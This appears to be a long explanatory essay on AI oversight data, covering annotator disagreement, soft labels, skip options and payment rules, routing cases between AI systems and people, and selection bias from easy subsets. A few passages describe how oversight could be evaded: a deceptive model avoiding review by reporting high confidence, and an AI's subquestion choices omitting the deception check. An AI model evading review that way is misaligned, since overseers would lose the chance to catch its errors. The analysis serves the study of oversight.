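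The result depends on people guessing at random when a case is hard. Suppose instead that 100 of the 900 hard cases are misleading, and each overseer is right on only 5% of those. All nine overseers will then agree on the wrong answer in about 63 misleading cases, and on the right answer in about the same number of easy cases, so only about half of the unanimous labels will be correct. Requiring overseers to be confident as well might not help, because Koriat found that confidence tends to follow consensus.

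Other researchers object that disagreement carries information. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that people still disagreed when the researchers collected more ratings or supplied more context. For example, if a man is sitting on a bench with a newspaper, some people will conclude that he is reading and others will not, and neither group has made a mistake.

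Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal measured such disagreement in 2020 with ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each item. Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs come from it, and at least 80% of people agreed on a label for only 179 of them. Disagreement is overrepresented in the dataset because its creators mostly chose items that had divided earlier annotators. In a 2022 paper on "human label variation", Barbara Plank treats such differences as an issue for data, modelling and evaluation.

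But some disagreement is error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes earlier work for overlooking that variation in labels contains both noise and signal. Someone may have clicked the wrong button, the question may have no single right answer, or a few people may have noticed something that the rest missed. Discarding the case makes sense if someone slipped, and does little harm if the question has no single right answer. It does much more harm if one reviewer in nine has found a real flaw in a program, since that may be the case a model most needs to learn from. A majority vote would be worse, because it would label the flawed program as safe. If people can confirm flaws more easily than they can find them, as Christiano argues, developers could show the minority's reason to the other reviewers and ask them to vote again.

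### Disagreement as a training signal

Developers can also train on the disagreement itself. If six out of ten annotators say "yes", developers can train the model to give "yes" a probability of 60% instead of treating it as the correct answer. Researchers call this a *soft label*. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that replacing soft labels with the majority's answer forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. It is simpler to draw one annotator's label at random each time the case appears in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that this method has the same training objective on average but adds noise, which grows with the amount of disagreement.

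Soft labels can seem better than they are, because collecting more labels per case also corrects mistakes in the original ones. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects. They had 480 people label images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possibility from 0 to 9, with about six people per image. They then trained small models on the original labels, the new majority labels or the full distributions.

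On the handwritten digits that divided people, replacing the original labels with the new majority changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction. Training on the distributions of human answers instead of the majority labels raised accuracy by one to five points. This training had a larger effect on the models' uncertainty. On the same images, the measured mismatch between the models' probabilities and the spread of human answers fell by between a third and 60%. These were small models reading digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution against expecting similar results for natural images, medicine or language.

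The spread of human answers, used as a soft label, is a good target for predicting how people will see something or recognizing that a case is ambiguous, but a poor one when most people miss the right answer. If 80% of overseers wrongly approve a program, a soft label trains the model to be 80% confident that the program is sound. This does less damage than the majority label, which trains it to be completely confident, but it still favors the wrong answer.

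## Letting annotators skip cases and routing cases to those who can judge them

An overseer who is unsure about a case can either guess or skip it. Guessing adds noise to the training labels, while skipping discards whatever the overseer did know. C. K. Chow worked out how to weigh the two in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognize patterns such as printed characters, and the same reasoning applies to people.

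### When to skip

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a skip and zero for a right answer. The average penalty for answering is then the chance of being wrong. *Chow's rule* is to answer when that chance is at most c and to skip otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The best policy is to say "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, say "no" if it is below 20%, and skip if it is in between. An overseer doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, skipping a yes-or-no question is never better than guessing.

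One kind of error is often more harmful than another. If the penalty is 10 for approving a faulty program, 1 for rejecting a sound one and 0.5 for skipping, an overseer should approve a program only when at least 95% sure that it is sound. They should reject it if it is more likely to be faulty than sound, and skip it otherwise.

The penalty for skipping a case determines both coverage and selective accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated overseer has 1,000 yes-or-no cases to judge. She is 95% sure of 100 of them, 75% sure of 200 and 60% sure of 300, and has no idea about the other 400. The last column of the table uses the formula from earlier sections, with every label weighted equally.

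| Cost of a skip | Overseer labels a case if at least | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% sure | 10% | 95% | 81 |
| 0.3 | 70% sure | 30% | 82% | 120 |
| 0.45 | 55% sure | 60% | 71% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 50% sure | 100% | 63% | 63 |

The strictest threshold gives the most accurate labels, but the 70% threshold gives about 50% more information in total. Recording the overseer's confidence and weighting each label accordingly would do better than any threshold, giving the equivalent of 143 perfect labels. These totals assume that errors are random, so they don't apply when some cases mislead the overseer.

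Designers usually fix one side of the trade-off between error rate and coverage. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains that they look for either the lowest error rate that still leaves enough coverage or the highest coverage at an error rate they can accept.

Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities it uses are badly wrong, according to work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). People's probability estimates are often badly wrong. In the experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, people were right on only 70% to 85% of the answers they were certain of. With c = 0.1, the rule calls for skipping any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, so they should have skipped even those.

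### Why a skip button is not enough

People may not skip the right cases even if they know which ones those are. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, note that clients usually pay crowdworkers per completed task, which encourages them to answer questions they are unsure of. If a right answer earns five cents and a skip earns nothing, a guess on a yes-or-no question earns 2.5 cents on average, so people always expect to earn more by guessing than by skipping. If a skip earns as much as an answer, people earn money fastest by skipping everything. A quota of completed cases also encourages guessing. Experts may also be too proud to admit that they can't judge something in their field.

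Instructions can also discourage abstention. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking in which people could skip a sentence or mark it "Can't confidently assess", but were asked to try to avoid both. The researchers counted that mark as an error when calculating accuracy. This makes sense for measuring accuracy on a whole dataset, but it means the results can't show how well people would have chosen which sentences to skip.

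One way to balance the incentives is to pay five cents for a right answer, four for a skip and nothing for an error. Annotators can then expect to earn more by answering than by skipping only when they are more than 80% sure. However, someone who skips every question without reading it earns 80% of the maximum.

### A payment rule that rewards honest skipping

Shah and Zhou propose multiplying rewards instead of adding them. The developer hides some test items with known answers among the other questions and chooses a confidence threshold T. Each right answer on a test item multiplies the worker's bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

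With a threshold T of 80%, five test items and a maximum bonus of $1, the bonus starts at about 33 cents and grows by 25% with each right answer. Suppose a worker has a bonus of B and is right on the next test item with probability p. Skipping leaves the bonus at B. Answering raises it to B/T if the worker is right and cuts it to zero otherwise, for an average of pB/T, which is more than B only if p is greater than T. Because workers don't know which questions are test items, they have a reason to apply this rule to every question.

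Shah and Zhou prove that this rule, under which a single mistake loses the worker everything, is the only one that meets two modest conditions. Workers must earn the most by answering whenever their confidence exceeds T and skipping otherwise, and those who get every test item they attempt wrong must receive the minimum payment, taken here as zero.

The proof depends on what happens when a worker's confidence is exactly T. Answering and skipping must then pay the same on average:

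T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

A worker who gets one test item wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If this worker had instead attempted a second item at confidence T, their average pay would also have to be zero. Since payments can't be negative, the worker must earn nothing even if the second answer is right. Repeating the argument for each further item shows that any error must reduce the bonus to zero. With "pay if wrong" at zero, the equation reduces to T × (pay if right) = pay if skipped, so each right answer has to multiply the bonus by 1/T.

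The rule also pays little to people who make no effort. The table compares it with a scheme that has the same threshold and maximum but adds 20 cents for each right answer and 16 cents for each skip.

| What the worker does on the five yes-or-no test items | Average bonus when rewards add up | Average bonus when rewards multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all of them correctly | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Skips all of them | $0.80 | $0.33 |
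| Guesses on all of them | $0.50 | $0.03 |

Shah and Zhou prove that paying nothing to people who skip every question gives some people a reason to guess, because anyone who is unsure about every question has nothing to lose by answering. To avoid this on a very hard task, developers have to pay some people who contribute no labels.

They tested the rule in 2013 with nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The tasks included spotting the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment per right answer, 35 had an "I'm not sure" option with the new payment rule, and 35 also chose between two levels of confidence.

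In the bridge task, a right answer marked "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5, and a wrong one reduced it to zero. At the lower confidence level, a right answer multiplied the bonus by 1.4, and a wrong one halved it. Workers would therefore earn the most by skipping when less than 56% sure and choosing the top level only when more than 83% sure.

With the new forms, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. Skipping leaves fewer labels per question, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most comparisons, the votes from the form with a skip option had fewer errors, often half as many or fewer.

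The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. The ordinary form had neither the rule nor a skip option, so the skip option alone might have produced much of it. Shah and Zhou also doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few small tasks, and say that moderate changes to the amounts would probably have made little difference.

The rule would be harder to use for overseeing advanced AI because it requires test items with known answers, which are scarce when nobody can check the work. Developers could use planted flaws or cases that later events have settled, but overseers might learn to recognize them. If the answer key came from a vote among experts, the rule would reward people for making the same mistakes as the experts.

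The payments are also very uneven. With five test items, an overseer who gets 95% of their answers right would still lose the whole bonus about 23% of the time if they answered all five. A risk-averse overseer might skip cases they could judge well, although Shah and Zhou describe a version of the payment scheme that accounts for risk aversion if the developer knows how the overseer values money.

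Even a perfect payment rule can only get people to act on their confidence. On Koriat's misleading questions, students were about 70% confident but right only 31% of the time. With a threshold of two-thirds, a student who was 70% confident would expect to earn more by answering than by skipping, and would usually be wrong.

### Ties and "unsure" marks in preference data

When AI developers collect preferences between two responses, they often use a graded scale instead of a skip option. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta had annotators choose the better response and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The last category includes both annotators who judged the responses equally good and annotators who couldn't follow either response well enough to judge.

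Touvron and colleagues used the marks when training the reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they subtracted a margin m from the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − m))

The margin was largest for "significantly better" and zero for the lowest category, where comparisons still counted but required no extra gap. If the scores differ by 1, the formula gives 73% with a margin of zero but only 50% with a margin of 1, so with the larger margin training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

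The marks were informative, since the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on about 81% of the comparisons they had marked "significantly better" and about 55% of those in the lowest category. This shows that the model could predict the annotators' clearer preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences were correct.

For a later model, Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had marked one response as better or significantly better, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This resembles training on an easy subset, except that it selects for strength of preference rather than confidence. It drops pairs where an annotator is certain that one response is slightly better, and keeps pairs where an annotator strongly prefers a response whose errors they failed to notice. It also changes which kinds of cases the model learns from.

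Chatbot Arena, a public voting site launched in 2023, also had no "can't tell" option. Visitors compared responses from anonymous models and could vote for a tie or for "both are bad", but those who couldn't tell which response was better had to call it a tie or leave without voting.

### Sending people the cases an AI is unsure about

Someone other than the annotator can also decide which cases people should judge. One common method is to keep an AI's answer when the AI is confident and have people judge the rest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists combining labels from AI and human raters as one way to benefit from their different strengths.

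Jain and colleagues made fact-checking more accurate by using human votes where an AI system was unsure. The system searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of valid judgments that matched the most common one. On its own, the system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

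That gain amounts to about 30 sentences and is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff from among those that worked best on the same sentences. People were also less accurate on the selected sentences than on the others, where they were right about 82% of the time. The AI's confidence therefore identified cases where people were better than the AI, rather than the cases people judged most reliably.

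Giving people search results and quoted evidence from the AI raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping them.

Two later studies, which share a senior author with the fact-checking study, tested whether the approach works on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers science questions, long documents, factual searches and conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving the user. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to safety. The table shows accuracy in the three studies, using the majority or plurality vote as the human answer.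 "Perfect choice" means taking the human answer whenever only the people were right.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Routing by confidence | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average | 78.0% |

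In the study by Xu and colleagues, routing corrected a net of about four answers out of 952, too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all questions, but the AI's confidence did not identify those questions. People also did badly on the questions where the AI was least confident, getting 35% right compared with the AI's 38%. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

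Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, partly because they chose datasets on which AI models did poorly. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%, so sending every question to people would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points compared with using the AI alone. A router helps only if it can find a group of questions on which people are right and the AI wrong more often than the reverse. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was slightly worse than using either people or the AI, whichever was better, for every question.

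The "perfect choice" figures exaggerate how much people know, because they count lucky guesses as correct answers. If all of Shi and colleagues' questions had been yes-or-no and coin tosses had replaced the people, the coins would have been right on half of the AI's mistakes, and a perfect choice between the AI and the coins would have reached 83%. No real router could do this, because it couldn't predict the coin tosses from the questions.

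Some of the differences appear to be systematic. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at recognizing manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Sorting cases by type might therefore work better than sorting them by confidence, but neither study shows this.

Both teams also tried giving people AI help. Shi and colleagues showed some participants three possible answers from a model, in random order and with a short argument for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Participants' mistakes became more like the model's, which made their answers less useful for correcting it. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups might explain part of the drop.

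Xu and colleagues had a model split each question into smaller ones and send people those it was unsure of. This failed on every deception case in the test. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model sent people questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An AI that chooses which questions people judge can leave out the one that matters, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

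Some companies may use routing to decide how much human review an AI system needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the half of the cases used for development, at 72.5% and 72.8%. On the half each was most confident about, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. For the AI and human reviewers to meet a combined accuracy target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4.

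These figures assume that reviewers correctly judge 90% of the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure this, and they note that the cases sent for review may be harder than average. They calculate that Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study did far worse than that on the questions the AI was unsure about, though they were laypeople answering different questions.

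Routing by confidence also gives the AI some control over which cases people review. A deceptive model could avoid review by reporting high confidence.

### Ruling out options in one's own field

A specialist who doesn't know the answer may still know that one option is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. The methods described so far treat each case as one a person either can or can't judge, but *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such partial judgments.

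Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different field with its own specialist. For every question, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks only whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out only that answer.

These labels are enough to estimate how accurate an AI is. If the AI's answer is right, it never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it matches that option with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was chosen at random. Let q be the share of questions on which the AI's answer avoids the ruled-out option. Its estimated accuracy is then:

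accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

On four-option questions, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

But each complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, this is about 3.9 times as many labels with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues also give formulas for combining the two kinds, which a developer can use when a few ordinary labels are available.

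They tested the method on standard benchmarks and on questions from medicine and finance. They also used the estimate in place of true accuracy to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents performed better.

The formula assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer, and it magnifies their mistakes if they do. If there are four options and 5% of the complementary labels exclude the correct answer, an AI with a true accuracy of 70% will appear to be right only 61% of the time. The error is systematic, so collecting more labels won't remove it.

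For overseers, the main advantage is that the developer chooses each person's questions based on their field, so nobody has to rely on feeling certain to find the cases they can judge. But this works only if someone can list the possible answers and match each one to a field. That is natural for a diagnosis but much harder for a question such as whether an AI system has hidden goals, because "yes" and "no" don't fall under different specialties and there may be nobody qualified to rule out either.

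## Bias from training only on cases people judge confidently

When annotators skip the cases they can't judge, developers avoid training on many guesses. But the remaining labels can still teach a model the wrong thing, because they may be consistently wrong, or right but from cases unlike the skipped ones. More accurate labels fix the first problem, while the second requires labels on different cases.

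### Wrong labels and unrepresentative cases

Suppose annotators judge whether statements are true and feel confident about 300 of them. Of these, they correctly mark 150 well-written true statements as true and 120 clumsy false ones as false, but they also mark 30 well-written false ones as true. The labels are 90% accurate, and if the errors were random, they would be as useful as 192 perfect labels by the formula used earlier.

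But the rule "well-written statements are true" matches all 300 labels, while a model that judged every statement correctly would match only 270, so training favours the wrong rule. A test on more confident labels of the same kind would score the wrong rule at 100% and the correct model at 90%. If developers then used a model that had learned the wrong rule to check the output of a capable AI, all of it fluent and half of it false, the model would approve everything and be right half the time.

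These errors are systematic, so collecting more labels would not help. Similar errors occur in real datasets. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of contradictions and disagreements in language data, cites a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues on detecting toxic posts. Because of bias, annotators often wrongly labeled tweets in African American English as toxic, and models trained on such labels disproportionately flagged posts by Black authors.

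The second bias can arise even if every label is right. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 programs, of which 100 have obvious bugs, 100 have subtle bugs and 800 are sound. They reject the 100 with obvious bugs, approve 300 short, sound programs and skip the other 600. A model that rejects only programs with obvious bugs matches all 400 labels, and so does a model that rejects every faulty program. On all 1,000 programs, the first model is right 90% of the time but misses half of the faulty ones.

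These labels fit the right and wrong rules equally well, whereas the labels on fluent falsehoods fit the wrong rule better. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on other things, such as which features it learns most easily.

The same reviewers could cause the first bias by being overconfident. If they confidently approved the 100 programs with subtle bugs, the developers would have 500 labels. The obvious-bug rule would match all 500, while the correct rule would match only 400.

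Annotators who name only one of the objects in a picture may also tend to choose one that is easy to notice, such as a large or familiar object. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) suggests this as a likely limitation of its own simulation but doesn't test it.

### When the labelled cases can stand in for the rest

Let X be the model's input for a case, Y the correct answer and L the annotators' label. Let S = 1 if they labelled the case and S = 0 if they skipped it. Training on the labelled cases teaches the model P(L | X, S = 1), the probability of each label given the input, among labelled cases. Developers want it to learn P(Y | X), the probability that each answer is correct given the input, across all cases.

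In the example of fluent falsehoods, L differs from Y. To isolate the second bias, assume that every label is correct. The labelled cases then give the right probabilities if P(Y | X, S = 1) equals P(Y | X). Bayes' theorem shows when this happens:

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X)

The two are equal when the fraction is 1, which means that among cases that look the same to the model, annotators are equally likely to label a case whatever its correct answer is. This holds if their decision to skip a case depends only on X, for example on the length of a program.

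Even then, the labelled cases include too many short programs and too few long ones. Developers can correct this imbalance by weighting each labelled case by 1/P(S = 1 | X), a technique called *inverse probability weighting*. If annotators label one in ten long programs, each labelled long program counts ten times.

Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors often give a definitive test only to some patients, so they learn only those patients' true condition. Suppose they give 1,000 patients a quick test, which flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 50 of the 900 who are healthy. Of the 880 patients not flagged, 30 are ill. The doctors then give the definitive test to everyone flagged and to some of the others. The quick test detects 70% of the ill patients, but the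 doctors' estimate of that rate depends on which unflagged patients they choose to test.

| Unflagged patients who get the definitive test | Ill patients found among them | Estimated detection rate | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 chosen at random | 3 | 96% | 70% |
| The 88 who look sickest | 15 | 82% | 32% |
| None | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

In the first row, each unflagged patient who gets the definitive test stands for ten, and weighting recovers the right answer. In the second row, doctors chose whom to test by how patients looked, which nobody recorded. Weighting makes the estimate worse because it counts the 15 ill patients as 150, when there are only 30. In the third row, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

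Annotators can create the problem in the second row whenever they know something the model can't see. For example, if a reviewer ran each program and labelled only those that visibly crashed, the labelled programs would be faulty more often than skipped ones that look the same to the model.

The hardest cases belong in the third row. If annotators never label programs of more than 10,000 lines, the probability of a label, P(S = 1 | X), is zero for those programs, and weighting the shorter programs differently cannot replace the missing labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that whether a label is missing depends only on the recorded information and that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. Without such assumptions, the data may support only a range of possible values.

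If overseers label 10% of cases and a model is right on 95% of those, its accuracy on all cases could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%.

### Heckman's correction

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman describes his method for handling selection on unrecorded information and applies it to women's work and wages. Economists can observe wages only for women who have jobs. If having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not what employers would pay her, data on working women alone can still show a misleading link between children and wages.

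The method uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it. Suppose annotators score research proposals out of 100, but only those they feel able to judge:

quality = prediction from recorded features + u

the annotator gives a score if: predicted willingness + v > 0

Here u and v stand for everything the recorded features leave out. If they are correlated, the scored proposals will be better or worse on average than unscored ones with the same features. If u and v have a joint normal distribution, the average of u among scored proposals is ρσλ, where ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and λ depends only on the chance that a proposal gets a score. λ is about 0.2 when that chance is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50% and 1.8 when it is 10%.

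With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 points, scored proposals would be about 1, 4 and 9 points better than otherwise similar proposals in general. Heckman's correction estimates each proposal's chance of getting a score, uses that chance to calculate λ, and adds λ to the regression as a variable.

The correction can account for cues that nobody recorded, but it relies heavily on the assumed bell curve. As the chance of a score approaches zero, λ grows without limit, so the correction is largest where there is the least data to check it. The estimates are more reliable if something affects whether annotators give a score but not the quality of the proposal, as having children does in the wage example. Developers could introduce such a factor by randomly varying how much they pay annotators to skip a proposal.

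### Judges with different thresholds

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court cannot observe whether that defendant would have returned if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The missing outcomes make predictive models hard to evaluate, because released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

Their solution uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose two judges each handle 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the model choose ten to detain. If seven of those ten had failed to return, the model's 80 releases include 11 failures, three fewer than the strict judge's.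 The comparison uses only outcomes that the court observed, so it can't evaluate the model's decisions about defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

A newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues combines evidence from more than one group of decision makers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it using loans. If a loan officer rejects an applicant, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. Suppose the lender tries two approval policies on two similar groups of 100 applicants, and an AI system would approve 60 people in each group. The table shows what happens to those 60 under each policy.

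| Policy | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused a loan | Possible defaults among the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 44 | 2 | 14 | 2 to 16 |
| Lenient | 40 | 9 | 11 | 9 to 20 |
| Both combined | | | | 9 to 16 |

The strict policy shows that at least 44 would repay, and the lenient one shows that at least nine would default. Together they give a narrower range than either alone, although some uncertainty remains because nobody sees what refused applicants would have done. (The example ignores sampling error.)

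Developers could similarly assign cases at random to annotators who skip more or less often. But the extra labels from annotators who skip less often are only their opinions, whereas releasing a defendant lets the court observe whether the defendant returns. If these annotators are mostly guessing on the extra cases, including those labels makes the sample more representative but lowers label quality.

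*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) addresses cases that people almost always decide the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the training data may never show what they would have done if released. When a case has only a small chance of receiving a decision that would reveal the outcome, the paper proposes treating the usual human decision as the correct label.

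One test used calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, taking the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only for investigated calls do the data include whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days. In a partly simulated version, where staff were right to dismiss the calls they felt sure about, a model trained only on investigated calls did not generalize to the dismissed ones. Testing the model only on investigated calls hid this problem, and adding the staff's confident dismissals to the training data as labels fixed it. In the real data, adding these labels made little difference to measured performance, probably because staff confidently dismissed few calls.

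This solution is hard to apply to an easy subset. Hotline staff who always dismiss a certain kind of call are predicting that the risk is low, which gives developers a label, but overseers who always skip a certain kind of program aren't predicting anything. The method also assumes that consistent decisions are correct, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work.

### A higher threshold can hurt some groups

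Developers who have doubts about the easy subset might accept only the most confident labels. This usually raises average accuracy, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can lower accuracy on some kinds of case. They studied AI models that abstain when unsure, using five datasets in which a misleading feature often accompanies the right answer.

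In one of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to need treatment.

On a dataset of sentence pairs, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on all cases with its accuracy on the half it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the group with the second-lowest accuracy, but only from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest. When the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy in the worst group fell as it abstained more. On the other three datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

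To explain this, Jones and colleagues define a *margin* as the model's confidence, made negative when the model is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve or certain other symmetric distributions, the group's accuracy before abstaining determines whether abstaining helps or hurts. The table applies this to two groups of equal size whose margins follow bell curves with the same spread.

| | No abstention | Threshold of one standard deviation | Threshold of two |
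|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in group A | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| Accuracy in group B | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Accuracy overall | 60% | 68% | 76% |

In group B, wrong answers outnumber right ones, and the imbalance grows as confidence rises. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that a stricter threshold was working.

The experiments used models, but the arithmetic also applies to people whose confidence follows the same pattern. Koriat's misleading questions resemble group B because most people got them wrong and tended to be more confident when wrong.

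Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps by first training models to be about equally accurate on every group. Abstaining then helped every group. Their training method requires a group label for each example. Developers could similarly measure annotators' accuracy on each type of case before setting a threshold, but they would have to know which types matter and have some correct answers for each.

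### What "difficult" means when dropping difficult data helps

There is some evidence that leaving out difficult examples improves training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on comparisons between pairs of responses. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model without a separate reward model. They then repeated the training using only the easiest half of the comparisons.

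On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B won 12.5% of the comparisons after ordinary training and 28.9% after selective training. Llama-3-8B went from 15.5% to 25.3%. The selectively trained models tended to write longer answers, which judges can favor, but they still did better when the score was adjusted for length.

However, Gao and colleagues measured how difficult the examples were for models, not for people. They trained reference models on half of the data and called an example in the other half difficult if the models predicted its preference badly, meaning that its *validation loss* was high. The loss could be high because the example required a skill the models lacked, the label was wrong or the recorded preference was unusual.

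Gao and colleagues favour the first explanation. Larger models benefited from more of the difficult data. The best share of examples to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Correcting suspected errors with a reward model raised Mistral's win rate only to 13.1%.

But they also say that the very hardest examples are likely to be mislabelled. In one, a user asks to have a short phrase about a ferry trip punctuated, and the recorded preference is for a response that adds a long description of the route over one that just punctuates the phrase. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing bad labels, which would also fit the case for an easy subset.

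Selective training also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60% of examples, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues say the score dropped because many of the excluded examples involved mathematics and because the model often gave correct answers in a format that the test did not accept. The other three models also scored lower after selective training than after ordinary DPO, by about one to six points.

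We would expect this if the excluded examples taught something the remaining ones did not. A model's average score on chat responses can rise while it gets worse at the kind of task its developers left out of training. The relevant test of training on an easy subset is therefore the model's score on the skipped cases.

The filter may also fail to remove patterned errors. In the earlier example, reference models trained on some of the 300 statements would probably learn that fluent statements are true. They would then predict the 30 wrong labels easily, so the filter would count those labels as easy and keep them in the training data. A filter that removes cases that are hard for models might also remove cases people disagree about. *Conflicts in Texts* cites a 2024 study in which models trained on a single label per case did poorly when annotators disagreed, and often treated those cases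 as mislabelled or hard to learn.

### Checking the skipped cases

The most direct remedy is to choose some skipped cases at random and pay experts to settle them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains why some of this checking has to be random. It describes an AI system that scores possible actions and learns only from those it carries out. If the system scores an action too low, it may never try it and so never correct the score. Giving every action some minimum chance of being tried prevents this.

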